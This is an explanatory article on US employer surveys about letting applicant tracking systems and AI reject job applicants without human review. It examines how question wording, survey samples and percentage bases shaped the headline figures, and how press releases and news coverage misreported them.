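# Surveys of employers on letting AI reject job applicants without human review

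## What counts as rejection by software, and how surveys measure it

An applicant tracking system (ATS) is software that employers use to receive, store, sort and answer job applications. Resume Genius, a résumé-building company, surveyed 1,000 US hiring managers for its *2026 Hiring Insights Report*, and 71% said their company uses one. Many of these systems can reject an applicant before anyone opens the application, and since 2022 a series of surveys has asked employers whether they allow this.

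US headline figures published within two years of each other range from 8%, in interviews with 25 recruiters, to 74%, in a survey of managers, where the percentage covers only companies that use AI in hiring. The fieldwork for both took place in the second half of 2025, a month or two apart, so employers' habits cannot have changed enough to explain the difference. It comes partly from who answered, but a good part of it comes from what "reject" covers and which group each percentage is a share of.

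### The path of an application

How software screens a job application depends on the product and how the employer has set it up, but software vendors' help pages show a fairly common sequence. According to Kula's *AI in application screening*, the company's applicant tracking system runs its checks in this order: knockout rules, an optional fraud check, an AI score, and then any automation the employer has attached to a stage of hiring.

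A knockout question is a yes-or-no question about eligibility, such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the country, and a wrong answer can trigger rejection. It is the earliest point at which an applicant can be rejected without a person looking at the application. Vendors also apply the same mechanism to numbers and dates. Kula's *Auto-rejection rules and knockout questions* gives the example of a rule requiring at least five years' experience, which rejects an applicant who enters 3 "without any manual review". Kula's rules are off by default, and employers turn them on for each job. The equivalent feature described in *Auto-Reject Applications*, from the ATS vendor Ashby, runs only when an application is submitted. Workday's *Steps: Automatically Advance or Decline Candidates* also covers later stages, such as after a failed background check.

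The software also parses the résumé, extracting details such as skills, dates and past employers and storing them as data. In the systems whose vendors document the matter, a parsing failure leaves the applicant without a score but does not reject them, though job seekers often suspect that an unusual layout gets them rejected at this stage. Greenhouse, also an ATS vendor, puts résumés that its AI could not process in a group labelled "Needs manual review". HiredScore, the grading tool in Workday, gives no grade to a file in an unsupported format, according to Workday's *Concept: HiredScore Grades*. A recruiter who works down from the best grades may still never reach the ungraded applicants. A parser can also misread a résumé without failing. Kula, for example, has fixed a bug that kept the "Languages" section out of the scoring, so that applicants scored low for languages they had listed.

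Many systems use the parsed résumé to compute a match score, a number or rank for how well the application fits the job. Ashby shows the percentage of the employer's criteria that an applicant meets, Greenhouse sorts applicants into groups from "Strong match" to "Limited match", and HiredScore assigns grades from A to D. In some products, a low score is another way an applicant can be rejected without human review. Kula lets the employer set a minimum score below which the software rejects applicants automatically. The setting is off by default, and Kula advises customers to check scores by hand for a while before turning it on. Aotal, which sells a comparable AI add-on, lets a score below a lower threshold automatically trigger a "negative action". Greenhouse tells customers that its matching tool never rejects anyone for a low score.

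Applicants who are still in the running wait in a list. Ashby's *AI-Assisted Application Review* suggests sorting it by the percentage of criteria met, with the best fits first. Recruiters often stop opening applications once they have found enough good candidates. Several recruiters described this in Enhancv's *Does the ATS Reject Your Resume?*, a set of interviews by another résumé-building company, and one vice president of human resources called it "first-come, first-served". Everyone below the stopping point has an unread application, meaning one that no person opens, whether or not the software ever marks it as rejected. Workday itself warns that an applicant with a C or D may still suit the job. Its example is an engineer with a lesser degree and fewer but more relevant years of experience, whom a recruiter prefers to the A and B candidates but would find only by reading past them.

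The last step is a rejection message or silence. The timing of a rejection is a poor clue to whether a person or software made the decision, though applicants tend to attribute an instant refusal to a machine and a slow one to a person. Both Kula and Ashby let the employer delay an automatic rejection email by some working days. In Kula, people rejected by a score threshold get no email unless the employer separately turns it on, according to Kula's *Rejecting a candidate*. A formal rejection can also reach people whom neither a recruiter nor an algorithm assessed. An employer who closes a vacancy in Workday can tick a box that declines everyone still in the review and screening stages, according to Workday's *Example: Automatically Decline Remaining Candidates on Close Job Requisition*. The ATS vendor JOIN has a timer that rejects applicants without using AI. According to JOIN's *Auto-rejection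 for candidates in screening*, the feature also switches on automatically for companies that have been inactive for 90 days, and then rejects applicants who have been in screening for three weeks.

### Four events under one name

When a survey reports that "AI rejects candidates", the phrase may refer to any of four events.

| Event | What ends the application | Is AI involved? | Does a person look first? |
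|---|---|---|---|
| Failed knockout question | An answer on the form matches a rule that the employer wrote | No | No, unless the employer sends failures to a person |
| Content-based automatic rejection | Something the software finds in the résumé, such as a low match score | Yes, if a model produces the score; no, if the rule only counts skills or years | No |
| Low rank, application left unread | The recruiter stops before reaching it | Only if AI did the ranking | No |
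| Bulk approval of a machine's list | The recruiter selects a batch of low scorers and rejects them together | Yes, if AI scored the list; a person gives the order | At the list, but not necessarily at each résumé |

Knockout questions are not AI in any strict sense, because the software only compares an answer with a fixed value. Employers have used such questions for a quarter of a century. *Making The Most of Pre-Screening Tools* (2001), from ERE, a trade publication for recruiters, called pre-screening tools an increasingly standard feature of ATSs. It recommended asking about visa status or minimum education to sort applicants into two piles, "can consider" and "cannot consider". Scoring does not require AI either. Workday lets an employer assign points to multiple-choice answers and eliminate applicants with low totals.

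Ranking is just as old. eWeek's *How to Slice and Dice a Résumé* (April 2001) described recruiting services that parsed what job seekers submitted online and ranked them by qualification, and in some cases by their answers to questions modelled on personality tests. Kula's present-day version compares the résumé with a profile that the recruiter can write in ordinary sentences. This is AI by any definition, but the recruiter still receives a ranked list, as in 2001.

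Nor did AI create the unread application. In 2005 the Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP), the part of the US Labor Department that checked government contractors for discrimination, had to settle who counts as an applicant when résumés arrive over the internet by the thousand. Under OFCCP's *Obligation To Solicit Race and Gender Data for Agency Enforcement Purposes* (2005), an "Internet Applicant" was, among other conditions, someone whom the employer had actually considered for a particular job and who had its basic qualifications. A contractor with 1,000 résumés could therefore draw 100 at random, or take only the first 50 to arrive, and leave the others alone, as Mondaq's *Who Is an Internet Applicant?* told its business readers. For the purposes of the rule, the people in the remainder were not Internet Applicants. (The government has since withdrawn the regulations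 that contained this definition, with effect from 26 October 2026, in OFCCP's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations*.)

People can reasonably disagree about whether a low rank counts as rejection. *Why You Didn't Hear Back* (2025), careers advice from the University of Washington, grants that it is "not technically" a rejection, because nobody has sent a refusal, but concludes that for all practical purposes software has rejected the applicant. However, a recruiter with time for 100 résumés out of 1,000 will leave 900 unread whatever the order, so the software determines only which ones. An applicant ranked near the bottom has good reason to call that rejection by AI, but surveys ask employers, who have equally good reason to say that AI rejects no one.

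Bulk approval also makes it unclear what counts as human review. The vendor 100Hires sells a workflow titled *Screen 50 Candidates in 5 Minutes with AI Scoring + Bulk Action*, which works out to six seconds per applicant, including scoring time. Ashby's users can filter applicants by the AI's verdict on a criterion and then act on the whole group. Greenhouse, which insists that people make every decision, lets a recruiter select many names in the scored list and reject them at once. A recruiter can use these tools to reject applicants without looking at their individual applications, which counts as human review only if the term requires no more than a person pressing the button. Surveys often leave the term undefined, so two respondents who use the same software in the same way can give opposite answers.

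Enhancv's results show how much such definitions can affect a survey's findings. Of its 25 recruiters, 8% reported automatic rejection based on content, while 84% relied on knockout questions. The two figures cannot simply be added, because some employers have a person review applicants who fail a knockout question, but a question that covered both practices could have produced a figure above 80% from the same recruiters.

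### From answers to a percentage

A survey's population is the group it is meant to describe, such as all US employers that hire staff, and its sample is the people who answer. Pollsters usually begin with a screening question that decides who may take part in the survey. Resume Genius used screening to confirm that its respondents were directly responsible for hiring, but such people may still not know how the ATS is configured. In Kula, for example, a hiring manager can see the scored applicants, but the recruiter on the job or an administrator typically sets up the scoring, including any threshold for rejection.

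Many samples come from opt-in panels, whose members volunteer for online surveys, usually for a reward, and may differ from employers who never volunteer. Pollsters can correct some of these differences by weighting, but only those they have measured. They multiply each answer by its group's share of the population divided by that group's share of the sample, so that answers from underrepresented firms count for more.

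A percentage also needs a base, the group of respondents it is a share of. Imagine a survey of 100 employers in which 50 use AI in hiring, and 35 of those 50 let it reject applicants without human review. That is 70% of employers that use AI (35/50), or 35% of all employers (35/100). Both figures are correct, but a headline that shortens "70% of employers that use AI" to "70% of employers" is wrong. Anyone who knows the rate of AI use can correct the figure by multiplying the share among users by the share of employers that are users, which here gives 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35, or 35%.

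Survey reports sometimes omit which group a percentage is based on. Resume Builder's *7 in 10 Companies Will Use AI in the Hiring Process* reports that 51% of companies use AI in hiring and, shortly afterwards, that "82% of companies" use it to review résumés. The second figure cannot refer to all companies if only 51% use AI in hiring. If it refers to the companies that do, then about 42% of all companies (0.82 × 0.51) use AI to review résumés.

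Even when a percentage is calculated from the right base, a share of respondents is not the same as a share of companies, because a sample of 1,000 managers may include several from one large firm. A yes answer also doesn't show how widely a firm uses automatic rejection, which employers often configure separately for each job. A firm that uses it for one warehouse vacancy is counted the same way as a firm that uses it for every job.

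The share of employers that let software reject applicants is different from the share of applicants it rejects. Suppose that each of the 100 imaginary employers receives 1,000 applications, and that in the 35 firms that allow it the software rejects one applicant in ten. It then rejects 3,500 of 100,000 applicants, or 3.5%, in the same survey that yielded 35% and 70%. Few pollsters ask for the figures that this calculation needs. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* is an exception. In that survey, 65% of employers said that AI rejects candidates before any human review, but only 3% said that it rejects more than three quarters of them. The often-repeated claim that ATSs reject 75% of résumés before anyone reads them is about applicants, so a survey in which 74% of AI-using companies allow such rejections does not support it.

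## SHRM's surveys of human resources professionals, 2022 to 2026

SHRM, the Society for Human Resource Management, is a US professional association for human resources (HR) workers. It surveyed its members in February 2022. Among those whose organizations had "automation or AI tools", 64% said the tools automatically filter out unqualified applicants, which is about 16% of all organizations in the survey. SHRM has since published reports on three more surveys of AI in HR, but none gives a new figure for automatic filtering.

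### The February 2022 survey

SHRM sent its questionnaire to a random sample of active members between 1 and 17 February 2022, and 1,688 answered. It left out academics, students, consultants and retired members, so the respondents were people doing HR work for an employer. Nearly 1 in 4 said their organization used automation or AI to support HR work. The share was 16% among employers with fewer than 100 workers and 42% among those with 5,000 or more. Among organizations that used these tools, 85% said the tools saved time or increased efficiency, and 19% had seen them accidentally overlook or exclude qualified applicants or employees.

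SHRM's press release attributes the 64% to "HR professionals" without saying whether that means all of them or only those whose organizations have the tools. It must mean the second group, because only about a quarter of organizations have any automation or AI. The share of all organizations with tools that filter applicants is therefore about 16% (0.64 × 0.25), or roughly 270 of the 1,688 respondents. In a random sample of this size, the margin of error would be about two percentage points either way.

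The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because "nearly 1 in 4" is less than 25% and because the 64% may not be a share of all users. An SHRM article lists the 64% among the things that the tools help companies do, between saving time (85%) and identifying top candidates (44%). When SHRM asked about a similar list two years later, for *2024 Talent Trends* (2024), it asked only organizations that used AI in recruiting. If it did the same in 2022, the 64% leaves out organizations that used automation only for something else, such as staff training. Organizations that used AI in recruiting made up 64% of all AI users in 2024 (the match with the filtering figure is a coincidence). If their share was the same in 2022, only about 10% of all organizations (0.25 × 0.64 × 0.64) would have had filtering tools on this narrower base.

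HR Brew's *Nearly one-fifth of HR professionals say qualified candidates were excluded* (2022) misreported 19% of users as 19% of all HR professionals. The share of all organizations is about 5% (0.19 × 0.25). The article also reported 64% of users as 64% of the "HR professionals surveyed", which makes automatic filtering look four times as common as it was.

SHRM's *2023 Talent Trends* (2023) republished the same survey. It gives the fieldwork as 1 to 17 February 2022 and the sample as 1,688 members, so its "nearly 1 in 4" is the earlier result and not a separate confirmation of it.

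### What "automatically filter out unqualified applicants" covers

"Automation or AI" covers much more than AI. It includes knockout questions, so an HR manager whose applicant tracking system rejects everyone without the right to work could truthfully report using a tool that automatically filters out unqualified applicants. SHRM acknowledged this in its article on the survey, which described the technology as "AI—or more accurately intelligent automation".

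SHRM asked only about AI in its January 2024 survey, which allows a rough check on how much of this was AI. It found that 26% of organizations used AI in HR and that 62% of those had started within the past year. So at most about 10% of all organizations (38% of the 26%) could have been using AI in HR at the start of 2023, yet nearly 25% had reported "automation or AI" eleven months earlier. Some of the gap may come from people misremembering when they started using a tool, organizations that stopped using AI, or differences between the two samples. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that much of what members reported in 2022 was software that HR professionals in 2024 would not have called AI.

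The broad wording can also produce an undercount. Read literally, "automation" would include almost any ATS, and 71% of the hiring managers in Resume Genius's later survey said their company had one. Since only a quarter of SHRM's respondents reported using automation or AI, many must have understood the term more narrowly. Someone who thinks of an ATS as a filing system would have answered no and not been counted as a user, even if the ATS had knockout questions switched on. So the 16% figure probably overstates rejection by AI but may understate automatic filtering by software of any kind.

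The word "unqualified" causes a different problem because it is accurate only if the filter is right. A respondent whose software removes both weak and strong applicants has no accurate answer to give. The finding that 19% of users had seen qualified people excluded partly addresses this, but an employer can normally report such a mistake only if somebody has gone back to the excluded applications.

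"Filter out" is also vague, because software can filter an applicant out by sending a rejection, moving the application to a separate list, or hiding it from the recruiter's default view. In the last two cases, a recruiter can still open the application. SHRM did not report whether a person checks the applications that are filtered out. The closest evidence is that 68% of users said the tools had made the quantity of applications they had to review manually "somewhat" or "much" better. HR Brew took this to mean fewer applications to sort by hand, which is the natural reading. If that is correct, people at many of these organizations had stopped reading some applications they would once have read, but the answer does not show whether the software had rejected those applications or only placed them low in a list.

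### Three surveys about AI alone

For the later surveys, SHRM dropped the word "automation" and switched to recruiting respondents from its Voice of Work Research Panel, a standing pool of HR professionals who answer surveys for rewards.

SHRM found that 26% of organizations used AI in HR in January 2024, 43% in February 2025 and 39% in December 2025. The figures for recruiting are harder to compare because SHRM changed the group it used to calculate the percentages from one report to the next. The table gives all the figures as percentages of all organizations.

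| Fieldwork | Respondents | Use in HR | Use in recruiting | Closest figure to automatic filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | 1,688 | Nearly 25% (automation or AI) | No figure in the release | Up to 16%: tools filter out unqualified applicants |
| January 2024 | 2,366 | 26% (AI) | 17% | 6%: AI reviews or screens résumés |
| February 2025 | 2,040 | 43% (AI) | 22% | 10%: AI screens résumés |
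| December 2025 | 1,722 or 1,908 | 39% (AI) | 27% | 16%: AI reads and ranks applications |

The 2024 report's figures are the easiest to convert to shares of all organizations, because SHRM printed the base under each chart. Of the 26% of organizations that used AI in HR, 64% used it in recruiting, interviewing or hiring, which is 17% of all organizations. Of that 17%, 34% used it to review or screen résumés (6% of all organizations) and 10% used it to pre-select applicants for interviews (under 2%).

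In *2025 Talent Trends*, SHRM wrote that "just over half of organizations (51%)" used AI to support recruiting. This appears to be a share of the organizations that used AI in HR, because only 43% of all organizations used it anywhere in HR. On that reading, 22% of all organizations used AI in recruiting (0.43 × 0.51). SHRM added that 44% screened résumés with AI. If that is a share of those using AI in recruiting, as it was in 2024, about 10% of all organizations did so. A graphic in the same report gives 40% for recruiting and 42% for HR technology, without explaining what these percentages measure. They cannot measure the same thing as the 51%, because the graphic puts HR technology above recruiting, while the text describes recruiting as the most common area of use.

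The 27% of organizations using AI in recruiting in December 2025 is already a share of the full sample, because *The State of AI in HR 2026* describes it as half the size of the 54% that had no AI in HR and no plan to add it that year, which is also a share of the full sample. More organizations used AI in recruiting than in any other area of HR. House (2026) noted in *The Real Impact of AI in HR*, a preview for SHRM, that seven of the ten most common uses of AI in HR were in recruiting.

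SHRM published figures for individual tasks separately, in its *AI Field Manual for Employers*. According to the manual, 16% of HR professionals use AI to read incoming applications, extract qualifications and rank candidates against the job's requirements, and 11% use matching engines, which score the fit between candidates and vacancies. The two groups may overlap, so the figures cannot be added.

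The manual's 16% figure for ranking is most likely a share of all respondents, although the manual does not specify whether "HR professionals" means all respondents or only those whose organizations use AI in HR. It also reports that 20% use AI to write job descriptions. In February 2025, about 14% of all organizations did so (66% of the 22% that used AI in recruiting). If the 20% referred only to organizations with AI in HR, the share of all organizations would have fallen to 8% within ten months, which is unlikely for the most common use of AI in recruiting.

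### The fall from 43% to 39%

Taken at face value, SHRM's last two surveys show employers' use of AI in HR falling by four percentage points during 2025. Chance is unlikely to explain the fall, because the margin of error on the difference would have been about three points if both samples had been random.

A change in the question is a more plausible explanation for the difference. The 43% were organizations that used AI for HR tasks, whereas SHRM describes the 39% in December as organizations that have AI "adopted in their HR functions". The rest intended to launch it there within the year (7%), had AI only elsewhere in the organization (23%) or had no plans (31%). An HR officer who opens ChatGPT to draft a job advertisement uses AI for an HR task, but could reasonably say that the department has not adopted it. Such informal use was already common in January 2024, when 28% of AI-using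 organizations said that their tools came from somewhere other than a vendor or their own developers. The most frequent example was software such as ChatGPT.

The mix of respondents may also have changed. SHRM did not weight either sample, so any shift towards employers that use little AI would lower the total. In December, 60% of organizations with at least 5,000 employees used AI in HR, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. About 15% of the sample would have had to move from the largest group to the smallest to produce the whole four-point fall. That would be a big change between two surveys of the same panel, so a change in the mix of employer sizes probably explains part of the fall at most. A change in the mix of sectors could have a similar effect. In February 2025, 58% of publicly traded companies used AI in HR, compared with 19% of federal government employers.

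By contrast, the share of all organizations using AI in recruiting rose from 22% to 27% between the same two surveys. If employers had been giving up AI, recruiting, its most common use, would probably have fallen too. But these two percentages also come from questions that were structured differently, so the five-point rise is no more reliable than the four-point fall. SHRM did not follow the same employers from one survey to the next, so its data cannot show for certain whether employers gave up AI, but new question wording is a better explanation for the fall.

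SHRM gives two sample sizes for the December survey. The report's text puts the sample at 1,908 HR professionals, as does an April 2026 SHRM article. The methodology note puts it at 1,722, as does the note in SHRM's introduction to the field manual. The report also gives the number of respondents whose organizations do not use AI as 399, although 31% of either total would be more than 500. Dropouts could account for all three numbers, if 1,908 people started the questionnaire and 1,722 finished it, but SHRM does not explain them. The discrepancy probably has little effect on the headline figure of 39%. The 186 people in dispute are about a tenth of the sample, so their rate of AI use would have to differ from everyone else's by about ten points to move that figure by one point.

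### Résumé screening without a question about rejection

The share of all organizations that screen applications with AI rose from about 6% in January 2024 to 10% in February 2025 and 16% in December 2025. An upward trend is plausible, but the first two surveys asked about screening résumés, while the third described a tool that reads applications and ranks the candidates. The 16% from 2022 is for filtering by any kind of automation, and the 16% from December 2025 is for ranking by AI, so the matching figures don't show that AI use stayed the same.

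None of the three later figures measures rejection. Organizations can use AI screening to let more people through, as one large healthcare employer in the 2024 survey did. Its software looked for relevant experience as well as the required degree, so people without the degree also reached an interview. By SHRM's count, about one organization in six uses AI to rank applicants. Ranking does not in principle decide who is rejected, but SHRM warns in the field manual that "a flawed ranking excludes real people". It classes the practice as "Experimental", its label for uses that HR professionals see as high in risk and low in cost, and suggests that employers consider limiting such uses to controlled tests.

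SHRM seems to have dropped automatic filtering from its list of answers. Its 2024 list of reasons for using AI in recruiting still included saving time, identifying top candidates and reducing bias, which SHRM had also reported in 2022, but it did not include filtering out unqualified applicants. SHRM's list of 15 recruiting tasks did not include it either.

The questions that SHRM repeated give some idea of what a new question about filtering might have found. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of users who said the tools helped them identify top candidates fell from 44% to 23%, and the share who reported an improvement in the number of applications they had to review by hand fell from 68% to 49%. The share who said the tools wrongly excluded qualified people fell from 19% to 9%. The share who said the tools saved time changed little, from 85% to 88%.

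This is probably because the newer tools did less selecting. Among organizations that used AI in recruiting in January 2024, the most common use was writing job descriptions (65%), which cannot exclude a qualified applicant the way a filter can. The 64% from 2022 is therefore a poor guide to what AI-using employers did in 2024 or later. Multiplying it by the 43% who used AI in February 2025 would give 28% of all organizations, a figure with no basis in either survey.

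### Whom SHRM reaches and whom it misses

A professional association has better information about its respondents than a general consumer panel, where a screening question may be the only check that someone hires staff. In 2022 SHRM could sample its members at random and exclude those who did not work in HR for an employer. HR staff are also more likely than managers in other departments to know how an ATS is set up, although a specialist in pay or training may know that the company uses AI in hiring but not whether the AI rejects applicants.

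The 2022 survey has the soundest sample of the four, although it defines the technology most vaguely. The later surveys rely on an opt-in panel of HR professionals. SHRM members and non-members can join if they pass a qualification survey, according to the panel's guide from SHRM (2026). Panelists choose which questionnaires to answer and earn points towards gift cards. SHRM aims its invitations at making the panel representative of US HR professionals. In May 2024 people could join only by invitation, according to an earlier guide from SHRM (2024), but by March 2026 anyone could apply through an open link.

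SHRM's methodology notes give the number of people who responded but not the number invited, so readers can't calculate the response rates from them. HR professionals interested in AI may have been more likely to respond, particularly to the December 2025 survey, which was only about AI.

All four surveys leave out businesses that have no HR professional, where the owner or a manager does the hiring. The 2022 survey also excluded consultants, some of whom screen applicants for employers. Big employers carry more weight than they would if each firm were counted once, because several respondents may work for the same one.

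Large employers use the tools more than small ones do. If 64% of users filtered applicants automatically in 2022, regardless of their size, then about 10% of employers with fewer than 100 workers (0.64 × 0.16) and 27% of those with 5,000 or more (0.64 × 0.42) would have done so. Most firms are small, so the share of all firms would be closer to 10% than to 16%. Job seekers would have met such filters more often than that share implies, because large employers typically receive far more applications than small ones.

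## The Resume Builder and ResumeTemplates surveys

SHRM has published no figure for automatic filtering since 2022, but two résumé-help companies have asked managers about it directly. In Resume Builder's October 2024 survey, 71% of companies that used AI in hiring let it reject applicants without human review. In ResumeTemplates' August 2025 survey, the figure was 74%. Both firms announced these results as if they described all companies, but the shares of all companies surveyed were about 36% and 42%.

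### Resume Builder, October 2024

Resume Builder surveyed 948 business leaders through Pollfish, an online polling platform whose respondents are volunteers. Respondents had to be over 25, have a household income of at least $75,000, hold at least a bachelor's degree, and work at manager level or above in a company with more than 21 employees. A screening question also asked how much they knew about hiring at their company, but Resume Builder does not say how much they had to know.

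The size limit leaves out the smallest businesses, which are the majority, and Resume Builder found that larger companies are more likely to use AI. The income and degree conditions have little to do with hiring, so they exclude a warehouse supervisor who hires staff every week but has no degree, while admitting a finance director who knows the hiring process only in outline. *AI in Hiring* (Egan, 2025), an article for SHRM, quotes Alan Price, head of talent acquisition at the HR services company Deel, as saying that many companies using AI are unclear, even within their own teams, about where and how they use it.

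Resume Builder reported that 21% of companies let AI automatically reject candidates at all stages of hiring, 50% let it do so only at the initial résumé screening, and 29% kept human oversight of every rejection. Its heading "7 in 10 Let AI Reject Candidates Without Human Oversight" combines the first two figures.

The 82% said to review résumés with AI can only be a share of companies that use AI. In the same list of uses, only 0.2% "report not using AI in their hiring practices", although 49% of all companies do not use it. About 483 of the 948 respondents worked at companies using AI, and 0.2% of 483 is one person, who presumably first said that the company used AI and then could not name a use.

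The rejection answers must have the same base. They add up to 100%, so if the base included companies without AI, those companies would have had to choose one of the answers. Only human oversight of every rejection could fit them, so at least 49% of respondents would have chosen it, but 29% did.

The share of all companies that let AI reject candidates without human review is therefore 36% (0.71 × 0.51). About 11% let AI do so at all stages and just over 25% only at résumé screening. Another 15% used AI but had a person involved in every rejection, and 49% did not use AI in hiring. Resume Builder's summary, "Majority of companies let AI reject candidates without human oversight", is wrong because AI rejected nobody without human review at about 64% of the companies surveyed.

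The 36% estimate depends on Resume Builder's 51% figure for AI use. SHRM's survey four months later put AI use in recruiting at about 22% of organizations. If that is right, at most about 22% of organizations could have let AI reject applicants. SHRM asked HR professionals and included small employers, which lowers its figure, while some of Resume Builder's managers may have counted any applicant tracking system as AI. These differences could explain part of the gap, but 51% is more than twice 22%.

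### ResumeTemplates, August 2025

Ten months later, ResumeTemplates surveyed 1,399 full-time US workers, also through Pollfish. All held management-level positions and, according to ResumeTemplates, had extensive knowledge of hiring where they worked. Fifty-seven percent of respondents, or about 797, worked at companies that used AI in hiring.

The ResumeTemplates answers about rejection resembled Resume Builder's. HR Dive, a trade publication, correctly reported them as percentages of companies using AI. Of those companies, 35% rejected candidates on AI recommendations at any stage, 39% did so only in the initial stages, and 26% required human oversight of every rejection. ResumeTemplates gave the same base in its text but left it out of its summary, where it wrote that "3 in 4 companies" allow AI to reject candidates without human oversight. As a share of all companies, the figure is 42%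 (0.74 × 0.57), with 20% allowing it at any stage and 22% only in the initial stages.

The text and the summary also describe different things. In the text, companies reject candidates "based on AI recommendations", which would normally include cases where a recruiter reads the software's recommendation, agrees with it and rejects the candidate. In the summary, AI rejects people "without human oversight", which excludes those cases. ResumeTemplates did not publish the exact question, so it is unclear which description the respondents saw.

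Respondents who picked one of the first two answers had passed over the third, that a person oversees every rejection. A company could not honestly choose that third answer if people checked nearly all rejections but software alone turned away applicants who failed a question about the right to work. The 74% is therefore best understood as the share of AI-using companies in which at least some rejections happen without human oversight. The same applies to Resume Builder's 71%.

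Egan's article suggests that many of those rejections may come from simple rules. Mike Bradshaw, vice president of talent at the HR software company Pinpoint, told Egan that recruiters often automate tasks such as rejection emails triggered by basic criteria like location or experience, while AI that makes independent, nuanced hiring decisions is still the exception. As a vendor, Pinpoint has a reason to make the technology sound limited. But if managers had such emails in mind when they answered, both surveys partly counted knockout questions as AI.

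The respondents' worries are hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the 74%. Among companies using AI, 57% feared that it could screen out qualified candidates and 48% that it lacked adequate oversight. If 74% also let AI reject candidates without human review, then at least 31% (57 + 74 − 100) did so despite fearing the loss of qualified candidates, and at least 22% (48 + 74 − 100) did so despite worrying about oversight. Some managers may accept the risk in return for speed, since 54% said that AI definitely improves efficiency. Others may disagree with their company's policy. The overlap would also make sense if many respondents had something milder in mind than software rejecting people on its own.

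### Plans for 2025 and answers in 2025

Resume Builder also asked companies what they planned to do in 2025. It does not say which companies the resulting percentages cover, but they are most likely the 68% that expected to be using AI by the end of that year, and the table is based on that assumption. Except in the first row, each cell gives the percentage of companies using AI, followed in brackets by the percentage of all companies.

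| | Resume Builder, October 2024 | Plans for 2025, same survey | ResumeTemplates, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies using AI in hiring | 51% | 68% | 57% |
| AI rejects at all stages (2024) or at any stage (2025) | 21% (11%) | 16% (11%) | 35% (20%) |
| AI rejects only at the start | 50% (26%) | 49% (33%) | 39% (22%) |
| A person oversees every rejection | 29% (15%) | 35% (24%) | 26% (15%) |
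| First two rejection answers combined | 71% (36%) | 65% (44%) | 74% (42%) |

Among companies using AI, 29% said in 2024 that they kept a person involved in every rejection, and 35% planned to. In 2025, 26% said they did. The two surveys had different respondents, so these figures don't show whether companies followed through on their plans. Finding that out would require surveying the same 948 respondents again.

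Separate samples can show a trend if pollsters recruit them in the same way and ask the same question each time, but Resume Builder and ResumeTemplates did neither. Resume Builder published minimum requirements for income, education and company size, whereas ResumeTemplates mentions "demographic and screening criteria" without listing them. The reported answers also differ. A company that lets AI reject people after the résumé and a skills test, but not after an interview, had no accurate answer in 2024, because it does so neither at all stages nor only at the first, but in 2025 it could choose "any stage".

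That change probably explains much of the jump from 21% to 35% in the second row of the table. The jump is too large for chance alone to explain, because the margin of error on the difference would have been about five points if both samples had been random. The rise from 71% to 74% in the combined figure is within that margin, so it would not be evidence of change even if the two surveys had been identical.

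In the ResumeTemplates survey, 42% of all companies reported letting AI reject candidates without human review, close to the 44% that planned to in the 2024 survey. The totals are close only because two differences offset each other. Fewer companies used AI than the 2024 respondents had expected (57% against 68%), but a larger share of AI users let it reject people (74% against 65%). The plans for interviews were further off. In 2024, 23% of AI users relied on it for interviews and 19% planned to in 2025, but ResumeTemplates found 34%. Either the plans were a poor guide or the two groups of managers were too different to compare, and the surveys don't show which.

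### The forecast for the end of 2026

ResumeTemplates also announced that 1 in 3 companies thought AI was likely to run their entire hiring process by 2026. Of the 57% of companies using AI, 74% planned to use more of it over the following 12 months. Of those planning an increase, 62% thought it extremely or very likely that AI would run all their hiring by the end of 2026, and another 15% thought it fairly likely. Together, these two groups make up 32% of all companies (0.57 × 0.74 × 0.77), or about 1 in 3.

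So ResumeTemplates converted this result to a share of all companies but left the rejection result as a share of AI users, and printed the two in the same list. (Counting only the 62%, without the increase in use, would give 35%, also about 1 in 3, but this too requires multiplying by the 57%.) As printed, letting AI reject candidates looks more than twice as common as expecting it to take over hiring. As shares of all companies, the figures are 42% and 32%, or about 2 in 5 and 1 in 3.

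Kara Dennison, ResumeTemplates' head of career advising, considered the forecast realistic given how fast companies were adopting AI. The survey's results on interviews gave little support for that. Of the companies using AI, 34% used it for interviews. Half of those let it conduct interviews directly, and 6% of that half let it do so without human involvement. That is 0.6% of all companies surveyed, or about eight of the 1,399 respondents. For the forecast to come true, the share of companies fully automating interviews would have had to grow more than fiftyfold in 16 months, and those companies would have had to automate every other stage of hiring as well.

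Later surveys cast more doubt on the forecast that AI would run all hiring at a third of companies by the end of 2026. By SHRM's count, only 27% used it for any part of recruiting in December 2025. Resume Genius gave hiring managers more detailed answer choices for its 2026 report, and just 6% said that AI could advance or reject candidates with limited human review. Another Resume Genius report for 2026 put the use of AI-assisted video interviews at 18% and said employers used AI mainly for administrative tasks. With less than a month of 2026 left, the forecast has almost certainly failed if "run" means that AI makes the decisions.

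AI systems nevertheless conduct many job interviews. Axios (2026) reported in August that about 63% of US applicants had been interviewed by one. Trade press articles also describe employers adopting AI interviews, including Tilo (2026), *AI gets promoted to interviewer status in hiring, report finds*, and Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026). But the 63% is a share of applicants, not employers, and a few large employers can interview many applicants. Employers can also use AI to conduct interviews without letting it decide whom to hire.

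Employers have been under pressure to automate because of the volume of applications. According to Axios, recruiters handle roughly 291 applications per hire, up from about 100 in early 2021. Yet only 21% of recruiters were "very confident" that their systems weren't screening out qualified candidates, which is a reason to keep people involved.

ResumeTemplates did not define "run the entire hiring process", which could loosely mean only that a company uses AI tools at every stage while people make the decisions. Some companies may well have reached that point. The respondents who made the forecast worked at companies that already used AI and planned to use more, so they were the most likely to be optimistic about it. The rejection figure comes partly from the same people, and managers who expected AI to take over all hiring within 16 months may also have overestimated what it was already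 doing.

### How the claims changed in the retelling

Resume Builder was the first to distort the 2024 survey's results. Its press release, *Majority of companies are having AI reject candidates without human oversight* (2024), listed the 21% and 50% from 2024 alongside the 35% who planned to keep human oversight in 2025, which add up to 106%. The release also stated that 24% of companies using AI relied on it for entire interviews. In the full report, the 24% refers only to companies that used AI for interviews, who were 23% of AI users. Companies that relied on AI for entire interviews were therefore 2.8% of all companies (0.51 × 0.23 × 0.24), or about 27 respondents. Outsource Accelerator, a news site about outsourcing, then dropped the restriction to AI users and reported that 24% of companies let AI conduct entire interviews "without human intervention", more than eight times the correct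 share.

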